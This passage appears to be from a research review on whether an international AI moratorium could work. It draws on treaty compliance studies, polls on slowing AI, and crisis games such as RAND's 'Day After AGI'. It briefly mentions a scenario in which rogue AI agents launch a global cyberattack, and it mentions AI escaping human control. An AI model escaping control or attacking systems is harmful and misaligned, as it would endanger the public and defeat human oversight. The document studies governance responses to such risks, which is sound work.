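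The Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed, was much closer to an AI moratorium than the nuclear regime that followed. It would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. It argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If that is right, an AI agreement might have to wait until the United States and China feel equally vulnerable.

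Hatz also reports a more hopeful lesson. For a few years after 1945, serious people discussed surrendering a decisive weapon to an international authority, which would have sounded absurd shortly before. The chance was real enough that governments negotiated over it, but it was gone by about 1951.

### Visible cheating and available alternatives

| Case | What remained possible | How outsiders could detect cheating | How long cheating stayed hidden | Result |
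|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Most other genetic research | Hardly at all, if the work was secret | No known cheating | Ended after 7 months with safety rules |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Designing bombs and preparing tests | Fallout and seismographs | Soviet Union resumed openly | Collapsed after 34 months |
| 1963 test ban | Underground tests | Fallout, seismographs and satellites | No serious cheating known | Still in force |
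| Biological Weapons Convention | Nuclear weapons; defensive research | Spies and defectors | Over 14 years | In force, without inspectors |
| Montreal Protocol | Substitute gases | The gas itself, in the air | About 5 years | In force; CFC production nearly ended |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | Safer virus research; private money | Grant records | No known cheating | Ended after 38 months with a review process |

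Compliance was best where outsiders could detect a breach without the violator's help. This may matter more than having inspectors, since two of the most successful agreements in the table had none. The recombinant DNA pause is an exception if, as claimed, everyone observed it, but it lasted only seven months and required little of anyone.

The two pauses in biology ended in an orderly way because their organisers had planned a review that could replace the pause with rules. The test moratorium had no agreed way to end except a treaty, so when negotiations stalled, either side could leave without breaking a written promise. An AI moratorium "until it is safe" would have a similar problem unless its parties agreed in advance who would decide whether AI was safe.

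### Do states hold back more often than we think?

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, thinks that people underestimate how often states forgo powerful technologies. Examples in his survey, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that spread radioactive dust, and a bomb Edward Teller proposed that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The survey also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. States abandoned most of them, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

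Maas plausibly argues that these cases seem rare because the weapons states never built get less attention than the ones they did. When a state gives up a promising technology, people also tend to assume in hindsight that it would never have worked.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, but says that many need much more analysis. We can't use this number to work out how often states show restraint, because nobody has a matching list of technologies that states wanted and went on to build. The motives are also very mixed. Bureaucratic infighting helped to delay India's bomb and the Soviet Union's long-range missiles, and high costs contributed to the end of the nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas finds a genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public opinion in only a few cases. The nuclear count also includes programmes that a government merely considered, which are much easier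 to give up than those with a working laboratory.

The research group AI Impacts used a narrower definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but left it alone because of harms that would fall on others. By October 2023 it had investigated three. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of their value:

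- cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century;
- nuclear power in countries that restricted it, worth $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year;
- deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines sooner, worth $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

These sums show that societies sometimes forgo enormous benefits. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) attributes much of this to social norms backed by regulation. Regulators also have good reason to say no, because they get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well. Restrictions can then reinforce themselves. American nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when opposition and regulation began to limit construction and companies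 learned less as a result.

Korzekwa is most unsure about who was actually tempted to run such trials. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier saves many lives, but the manufacturer collects only a small part of the benefit, so the incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or cooling the planet.

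Norms can also break quickly. Climate scientists avoided research on reflecting sunlight until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, one of the most respected among them, published a paper on it. Within two years the number of papers grew more than twentyfold.

### Or only when it costs them little?

The pessimistic reading is that states give up a technology when it is not worth much to them or when they have a substitute. This fits the agreements between rivals in the table fairly well. The superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground when they banned them in the atmosphere, Nixon still had nuclear weapons when he gave up biological ones, and the chemical companies that had made CFCs sold the replacements. States cheated when they saw a large advantage in the banned technology, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

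But this reading can become circular. We infer that biological weapons weren't worth having partly from the fact that most states gave them up, and the Soviet Union's employment of 65,000 people to work on them is evidence that not every state agreed. Whether substitutes exist can also depend on the ban itself. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, industry had no ready replacement for many uses of CFCs, and companies invested in finding them because they expected the old market to close. A moratorium on frontier AI might similarly encourage work on narrower systems, such as programs that design drugs, but these would not give a government the military power it feared a rival would gain.

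The nuclear programmes are the best evidence against the pessimists, since few technologies matter more to a state's security. Argentina and Brazil, rivals with secret nuclear programmes, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Yet these countries did not face an enemy likely to attack them with nuclear weapons. Others that gave up their programmes, such as South Korea, had a nuclear-armed protector, which the United States and China do not.

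Both readings are partly right because they rest on different kinds of cases. Most of the examples that Maas and AI Impacts collected are decisions that one country or profession made under pressure from its own budget, regulators or public. They show that a valuable technology is less inevitable than it looks. The pessimistic reading better fits agreements between rivals, and an AI moratorium would have to be one.

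Maas is cautious about AI because past restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to any payoff, no profitable uses along the way, and a single institution in charge of it. AI companies earn money from each generation of models, and several of them compete. Korzekwa adds that the dangers of most earlier technologies grew with the amount built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, an agreement that worked as well as the Montreal Protocol, which had one serious breach lasting a few years, might still fail.

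## Statistical studies of policy spread and treaty compliance

Statistical studies cover many countries or treaties, so they can estimate how often governments copy each other's rules or keep their treaties. Historical case studies can't show this, because historians choose cases partly for how interesting they are. None of the treaties in the statistical studies is an AI moratorium, and most required much less than one would.

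### How lockdowns spread in March 2020

Within two weeks in March 2020, four of the five most common Covid-19 policies each spread to about 80% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. These countries had very different outbreaks, hospitals and populations. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines whether governments were responding to their own situation or to each other.

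The study used daily records for 36 countries from 15 January to 30 March. It covered five nationwide policies: school closures, workplace closures, bans on public events, limits on movement, and public information campaigns. For countries that had not yet adopted a policy, the model estimated how their circumstances affected the rate of adoption on a given day. It counted days from each country's first confirmed case. The results are hazard ratios, where 1 means that a circumstance makes no difference and 2 means that it doubles the rate.

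Each earlier adoption in the same region raised a country's rate of adoption by 32% (hazard ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). These effects multiply in the model, so three earlier adoptions would raise the rate to 2.3 times its original level. A country's own Covid deaths did not predict faster adoption, and using confirmed cases instead of deaths did not change the main results. Domestic conditions still mattered somewhat, since densely populated countries acted sooner and those with more hospital beds acted later.

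More democratic countries were slower to act. Each extra point on a 100-point democracy scale reduced the adoption rate by about 6%, though this result only just reached statistical significance. More democratic countries also reacted more strongly to adoptions by their neighbours. The published coefficients imply that another adoption in the region raised the rate by roughly 15% in a country that scored 70 and by roughly 50% in one that scored 90.

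It is hard to be sure that this was imitation, because neighbouring countries also share an epidemic. Sebhatu and colleagues found that allowing for the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March made little difference to their results. Adoptions across the whole OECD had a weaker effect than adoptions nearby, as we would expect if governments watch their neighbours, but also if the virus spreads regionally. Deaths lag infections by weeks, so a minister could reasonably have acted on what was happening in a neighbouring country before many people at home had died.

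There are some signs that governments copy each other's AI rules too. South Korea's law uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as President Biden's revoked order. But governments can copy inaction as well, as Britain may have done when it delayed its AI bill to align with the Trump administration. Sebhatu and colleagues also expect the lifting of restrictions to spread between countries. Their method would be harder to apply to AI laws. They studied 138 adoptions of five clearly defined policies, whereas comprehensive AI laws are much rarer and vary so much that it is hard to tell when one country has adopted another's.

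A neighbour's decision also affects a government's incentives differently in a lockdown than in a moratorium. When Denmark closed its schools, Norway gained nothing by keeping its own open. If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, however, a rival's restraint makes racing more rewarding. Influence between states can therefore be negative. The model in *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*, a statistical study of treaty ratification, allows one ratification to make powerful states either more or less likely to join related treaties. Evidence that Canada would follow France into a moratorium would tell us little about whether China would follow the United States.

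### What 224 evaluations found

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve their aims, which they and colleagues published in 2022. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties between more than two countries. Only about 82 reported results in enough detail to be combined, and these covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

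The evaluations measured outcomes as different as trade flows, pollution and child labour. To make them comparable, each result was converted into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect on average, and some evaluations found harm. The worst result was for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour.

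A z-statistic reflects the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Suppose one treaty cuts child labour by 10%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and another raises trade by 2%, with a standard error of half a percentage point. Their z-statistics are 1 and 4, although the first treaty may have done far more good. Trade economists have decades of figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while arms control scholars have only a handful of rival states to study. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the treaties with no measurable effect may have had too little rigorous study.

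Other reviews mostly support the exception for trade, but their support for the finance exception is less clear. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and finds that the World Trade Organization and its predecessor increased trade on average, though the individual estimates vary widely. *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*, by Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki, combines 2,107 estimates and finds that agreements to protect foreign investors had a near-zero effect on investment. Many of those agreements bind only two countries, so the 2022 review would have excluded them.

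### Two treaties with penalties

The review's most quoted finding is that enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. An enforcement mechanism is a specific penalty that a court, committee or other authority can impose, such as a fine or expulsion. Rules on complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater effectiveness. If this held for AI, a moratorium with inspectors but no penalties would have almost no effect.

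The evidence for it is very thin. The counts in the table come from Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*.

| Field | Treaties reviewed | With enforcement mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the finding about enforcement mechanisms rests on a comparison of two environmental treaties with 31 others. Some other feature of those two, such as a cheap technical solution, could explain the difference. None of the security treaties had an enforcement mechanism, so the review has no direct evidence on whether one would help there. In trade and finance, treaties worked equally well with or without an enforcement mechanism, as Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The team had at least planned to compare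 enforcement mechanisms in advance, according to the protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it did not pick this result after searching through many others.

Poirier also said that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to have more effect than those with hundreds. He suggested that small groups may be more like-minded or feel more accountable to each other. This is encouraging for a moratorium, which might need only a few essential members, but the United States and China are not like-minded.

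Studies found that treaties had the largest effects at signing, smaller ones at ratification and none when they came into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman, who wrote that summary, infers that treaties work mainly through the contacts and shared norms that negotiations create. Governments may also sign treaties when they have already decided to change their policy, in which case the change would have happened without the treaty.

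### High compliance with easy promises

Many international lawyers think states nearly always obey treaties, which may seem at odds with how little treaties do. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, regard the lawyers' belief as an assumption that nobody can test. They ask, for example, how to score Iraq's compliance when it invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They think the opposite view, that states keep their word only when it suits them, is equally impossible to prove.

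They still think it more useful to assume that states tend to comply. A government accepts only treaties it considers in its interest, and usually spends years negotiating them. Once a treaty is in force, following it becomes an official routine, and ministers don't have time to reconsider every rule. An official who wants to break the treaty has to persuade colleagues who feel bound by it.

Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom break treaties deliberately. States more often fail to comply because the text is unclear, because they can't control what their companies and citizens do, or because social and economic changes take time. Chayes and Chayes therefore favour clearer rules, technical help and more transparency, and think sanctions are rarely worthwhile. They use the 1963 nuclear test ban as an easy case, since any government can refrain from testing a bomb in the atmosphere. A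 treaty on sulphur pollution is harder to comply with because the state has to regulate power stations and drivers. An AI moratorium would fall somewhere in between. Private companies do most of the work, but a few large data centres are easier to regulate than millions of cars. The United States and China would therefore have little basis for claiming they were unable to comply, though they could easily disagree about what counts as frontier training.

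In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance with treaties is high but think it proves very little. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestra's rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. Governments similarly avoid treaties they expect to break.

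Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. States gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need harsher penalties. In one of their examples, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% is stable if cheating brings two periods of renewed high tariffs. The deepest cut that any threat of renewed tariffs can sustain is about 37%, and it requires a threat to abandon cooperation forever.

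The arms control record fits this argument fairly well. The first Soviet–American agreement on missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers roughly where it was. The second, in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Members repeatedly violated the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which was much more demanding. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded the limit of 33,000 tons by nearly 3,000. Coe and Vaynman still count limits on large warships as the most successful arms control between the world wars. Both the argument and their assessment may be right, because a demanding treaty can achieve a great deal even if its members cheat slightly.

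Downs and colleagues are less convincing about the deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces that were agreed as the Cold War ended. These agreements had no formal penalties, but they discount them because the Soviet political system was collapsing. That is reasonable in itself, but the theory becomes very hard to refute if every seemingly deep treaty without penalties is reclassified as shallow.

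Their argument does explain how most treaties can achieve little even when states comply with them. Governments will comply almost perfectly with a treaty that requires roughly what they had already planned to do, but the treaty will have almost no effect.

### Who signs in the first place

Suppose a treaty has no effect. Of 100 countries, half favour the policy it requires and follow it 90% of the time, while the other half dislike the policy and follow it 30% of the time. If 40 of the countries in favour sign, but only 10 of the others, signatories will follow the policy 78% of the time and non-signatories 42%. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that the treaty raised compliance by 36 percentage points. Comparing only countries with similar attitudes would remove the error, but attitudes are hard to observe.

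Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty commits countries not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Political scientists have disagreed about whether it changes what governments do. Simmons (2000) found that countries that accepted the commitment were less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used a statistical model meant to correct for both observed and unobserved reasons for signing, and concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that this correction relied on strong assumptions about how the unobserved reasons were distributed. They matched signatories with similar non-signatories and found an effect close to the original one. But matching can't remove unmeasured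 differences, so which result one accepts depends on which assumptions one finds more plausible.

Simmons and Hopkins also point out that a treaty can screen its members and constrain them at the same time. Screening can be useful too, because other governments can learn something about a country's intentions from its signature. But screening would do little for an AI moratorium if it screened out the United States or China.

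### From many treaties to a few essential members

A moratorium would be extremely deep by Downs and colleagues' definition. They suggest judging depth against the trend before an agreement, and training compute for leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year. After a two-year freeze, the largest training runs would use 1/25 of the compute the trend implied. If a pacing agreement instead slowed growth to threefold a year, they would use about a third of it after two years, which is still a large departure. High average compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with a moratorium. The review found that most treaties have little effect, but this is also weak evidence that a moratorium would change nothing if states complied.

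Average compliance also matters less when every essential member has to comply. If each member independently had a 90% chance of keeping a moratorium, the chance that all would keep it would be 81% with two members and 59% with five. An environmental treaty with 190 members can survive violations by 19 if none is a large polluter. A small group has a compensating advantage, because each member can make its compliance depend on that of the others, so their decisions would not really be independent.

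Trade treaties may be a poor model for penalizing violations of an AI moratorium. A country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, and the damage to each side is limited. The obvious response to a secret training run is to resume training too. That would punish the violator only if it stood to lose more from a renewed race than it had gained from its head start, and would expose the retaliating country to the danger the moratorium was meant to prevent.

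Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute resolution combined. If American and Chinese leaders became much more afraid of AI, they would want to slow its development even without a treaty, so the same moratorium would be a shallower treaty and need weaker penalties.

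## Surveys, survey experiments and crisis games

Elected leaders have more reason to slow AI down if their voters want them to. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but the number who would support a halt depends heavily on the question's wording. Survey experiments can show which terms of an agreement people prefer. In crisis games, players act as officials who have to decide quickly.

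### Stop, slow down or carry on

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast, or wanted companies to slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%.

The lowest and highest figures come from two September polls, conducted less than two weeks apart, that both asked whether American AI companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up. In the CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, 12% chose to stop and 43% to slow down. In the Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, 30% chose to stop and 47% to slow down. The margins of error, 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points, are far too small to explain the gap on stopping.

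The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac asked about companies stopping or slowing down only "until their safety can be evaluated", whereas CBS gave no reason or end point. Quinnipiac's version is closer to a moratorium because it includes a condition for ending. But evaluating a system's safety is a much easier condition to meet than proving the system safe, so some of the 30% might not support a longer halt.

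Two surveys from 2025 asked directly about a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 American adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it. Respondents were first told that some experts had proposed the idea, which may have made it more attractive. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the best-known call for a pause in 2023, found that just under two thirds of its respondents supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. Yet half expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, so many people seem to support a pause without expecting one.

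### A ban compared with what?

The AI Policy Institute, an American polling and research group, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for a ban on local data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38% when it was data centres with them.

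The institute concludes that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting a lack of rules. That is plausible, but the question also made the standards very attractive by including guardrails to prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. Respondents could therefore have the main benefit of a ban without giving up better AI. Supporters of a moratorium doubt that standards can achieve this, and the question did not include that argument.

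In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Since 66% chose standards over the ban, at least 48% of respondents must have both agreed with this statement and chosen standards. These answers are compatible, because a model can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. Still, a campaigner for a halt could cite the 82%, and an opponent could cite the 21%.

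Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, so proposals to let those companies decide how fast to develop AI might be much less popular.

### Does mentioning China change the answer?

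President Trump's main public argument against slowing down was that China would catch up, but mentioning China in a poll seems to make little difference. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 preferred careful development. In an Axios Harris poll from the same year, 77% favored getting AI right and 23% favored developing it quickly, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, which doesn't mention a rival country in its description of the question. The two questions also differ in other ways, so this is only a rough comparison.

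In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research, most preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. In a September Associated Press poll on what the government should prioritise, about 8 in 10 adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

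But in an earlier Change Research survey, most Americans wanted to keep their country's lead in AI and slow China's progress. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found in 2024 that a plurality considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. It concluded that the threat of China can weaken support for restrictions, although rapid development still had only minority support.

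These questions are about regulation or general caution, and a voter who would accept a smaller lead might not accept a halt while China carried on. None of the polls included the question a moratorium would raise, which is whether the United States should stop if China stops too and inspectors can check.

### A growing gap between the parties

AI was not a very partisan issue in early summer. In an Economist/YouGov poll that ended on 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By early October, the figures in Hendrix's comparison were 82% and 59%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 23. In the meantime, Trump had rejected a slowdown and Democrats had attacked him for it before the midterm elections. The October figures cover only registered voters, and the results for each party are less precise than those for the whole sample, so part of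 the change may not be real.

If voters are following their parties' leaders, public support for a moratorium is less secure than it appears from the overall figures. The US Senate can approve a treaty only with a two-thirds majority, which would be very hard to reach if restraining AI became a Democratic cause. But Republican voters might support a pause that a Republican president had negotiated.

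### Opinion outside the United States

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best comparison between countries, based on a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in seven countries. Respondents in all seven supported regulating AI, and support was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and were national or international. People chose safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Government authority and international rules each made a proposal only about 3 points more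 likely to be chosen.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
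| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |

People preferred international rules in every country in the experiment except the two that a moratorium needs most. But the experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people might feel differently about frontier development. Support for international rules was strongest in the questions about warfare, where one country's choices can most obviously harm another.

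Survey answers from China are harder to interpret. China's government already regulates AI heavily, so a respondent who says that AI needs regulation is agreeing with official policy. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) also reports an Edelman survey in which 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% of Americans. Chinese leaders do not have to win competitive elections, so public opinion would probably put less pressure on them to slow AI development.

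A January 2025 poll for the campaign group ControlAI found that 60% of adults in Britain favoured banning the development of AI smarter than humans. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concluded from a comparative survey in April 2025 that citizens did not want governments to weaken AI rules, but the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems in 2026.

Fear of AI does not always make people want restraint. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety-first rules. But *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, found that those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers had expected the opposite. One possible explanation is that people who are frightened of AI want their own country to have it too. If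 so, a campaign that made people more afraid of AI might increase support for both domestic safety rules and an arms race.

### Which terms would people accept?

A larger conjoint experiment tested the terms of a global agreement. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Their proposals varied in four ways:

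- the number of countries taking part, from 40 to 160;
- who led the drafting: the United Nations, the United States, China, the European Union, or India and Brazil;
- whether enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent;
- which problem the agreement covered, such as autonomous weapons, job losses or the use of personal data.

People most strongly preferred broad participation. They also preferred some enforcement to none, and drafting led by the United Nations. These effects were modest. Proposals with a given feature won roughly 40 to 55% of their comparisons, where 50% would mean the feature had no effect. No single term was therefore likely to make an otherwise acceptable agreement unpopular.

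The experiment is only partly relevant to a moratorium, because respondents were not asked to accept a halt. The proposals differed only in how many countries would join, and one with 160 members did not specify whether China was among them. Yet a pact between the United States and China could be very effective with few other members. The experiment also did not vary inspections, and a respondent who supports global enforcement might still object to foreign inspectors in American data centres.

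Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among the specific options, partnerships between several countries, or between government and business, were the most popular. In the same survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10.

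Respondents who were more worried about Chinese dominance were more likely to trust the US government. Each extra point of concern, on a scale up to 10, was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above". Concern about China had no clear link with trust in a multinational partnership, so it did not seem to turn people against international control. But the question did not specify which countries would belong to the partnership, and many respondents may have imagined allies.

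Parallel surveys in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* (Li, 2026) found that Americans and Chinese people trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. People who saw AI as socially beneficial and supported international cooperation were more trusting, even of the rival. In a stag hunt, where each country prefers to cooperate only if it expects the other to do so, such distrust is enough to keep both countries racing.

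A University of Maryland poll presented Americans with arguments for and against a treaty on autonomous weapons before asking for a decision. One argument against it was that enemies who used such weapons could gain a military advantage. 74% wanted their government to work towards a ban on developing these weapons, enforced by an international agency, down from 81% in 2024. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answer. This is better evidence than a one-line question because respondents had heard the main military objection, but unlike governments, they would not have to answer for a military defeat.

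### What officials think

Politicians can ignore very large majorities. After the Sandy Hook shooting, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks for all gun buyers, but the Senate blocked a narrower proposal. Surveys of the legislators and senior officials who make the decisions are therefore more relevant, but they are much harder to conduct.

In surveys of local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023, Hatz and colleagues found that most supported government oversight of AI, and that Republican officials moved towards majority support after the release of ChatGPT. Local officials' views seem broadly similar to the public's. However, local officials do not negotiate with China, and the surveys took place before AI became so central to American foreign policy.

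Lundgren and Tallberg compared ordinary respondents with an "elite" group who had high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs. Both groups preferred safety to innovation, but the elite group did so less strongly and was more supportive of government authority. The groups did not differ significantly on international rules. Few members of the elite group hold public office, so they are at best a rough substitute for officials.

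Direct evidence on cooperation with China is less encouraging. In a randomised experiment on funding for joint research, American policymakers gave unconditional support much more often to projects with partners in Germany than to those with partners in China. If they are equally wary about AI, they might resist even a modest joint project with China to develop inspection methods.

### Playing the United States and China

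In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, or AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They all try to develop radically transformative AI. The designers started with free-form role-play in 2018 and introduced a more rigid format in 2019.

Facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years reported several recurring patterns: races between players were destabilising, companies' interests were difficult to align with those of their countries, and international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. The facilitators' experience is useful for noticing how agreements fail, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often real governments would reach one.

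The finding that cooperation was crucial also depends on the game's rules. If the designers make careless development likely to end in disaster, racing will often end that way. Formal race models have the same problem. How players behave under the rules is more informative because it can surprise the designers, though the players have nothing real at stake.

### The day after AGI

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Each scenario combines an immediate emergency with a sign that AI is about to transform the world. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players work out what the events mean and recommend a response.

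Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, covering nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or an average of about 13 players per session. Players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The number of sessions has since grown to hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, describe a scenario about biological weapons that led to proposals for better disease surveillance, stronger intelligence and monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. Those proposals would help a government cope with dangerous AI but would not stop anyone from developing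 it.

This should not be treated as evidence that officials would reject a moratorium. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction, and a committee in an emergency naturally looks for things it can do immediately. The players also all represent the American government. They can recommend an offer to China, but nobody represents China in deciding whether to accept it. The exercises are therefore better for finding gaps in American planning than for estimating the chance of an international agreement.

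Scenario writers also remove uncertainty that real officials face. Players in "Robot Insurgency" know from the scenario that they are responding to rogue AI. A real committee might spend much of a crisis arguing about whether the AI had escaped control, whether a foreign government had sent it, and whether the company's account was honest. Even after the real attack on Hugging Face, Trump dismissed the wider dangers.

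Some governments take part in such exercises. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start preparing for the most challenging scenarios immediately. Officials who had worked through a crisis in advance might respond faster to a real one, but they could use the time saved to compete as well as to cooperate.

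### Would a crisis make cooperation more likely?

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot experiment on whether thinking about a crisis changes people's forecasts. In it, 42 people from an online community interested in AI risk estimated the probability of four cooperative actions by the United States and China, about half of them after reading a scenario in which AI drives a national conflict. The pilot suggests that reading the scenario may raise these estimates, but with about 21 people in each group, only a very large effect could be distinguished from chance. Even a reliable increase would show only that the scenario changed readers' expectations, not that a crisis would change what governments do.

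The most consistent finding across the surveys and games is that trust matters. Americans say they want AI developed more slowly and kept under human control, but American and Chinese respondents each trust the other's government least, and American policymakers are wary even of joint research. Players of Intelligence Rising often struggled to escape a race despite strong reasons to cooperate. Doubt about whether the other side would also slow down therefore looks like a bigger obstacle to a moratorium than public reluctance to do so. American public support for slowing and controlling AI also goes far beyond government policy. In the Associated Press poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

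## Draft agreements to halt or slow AI, and their enforcement

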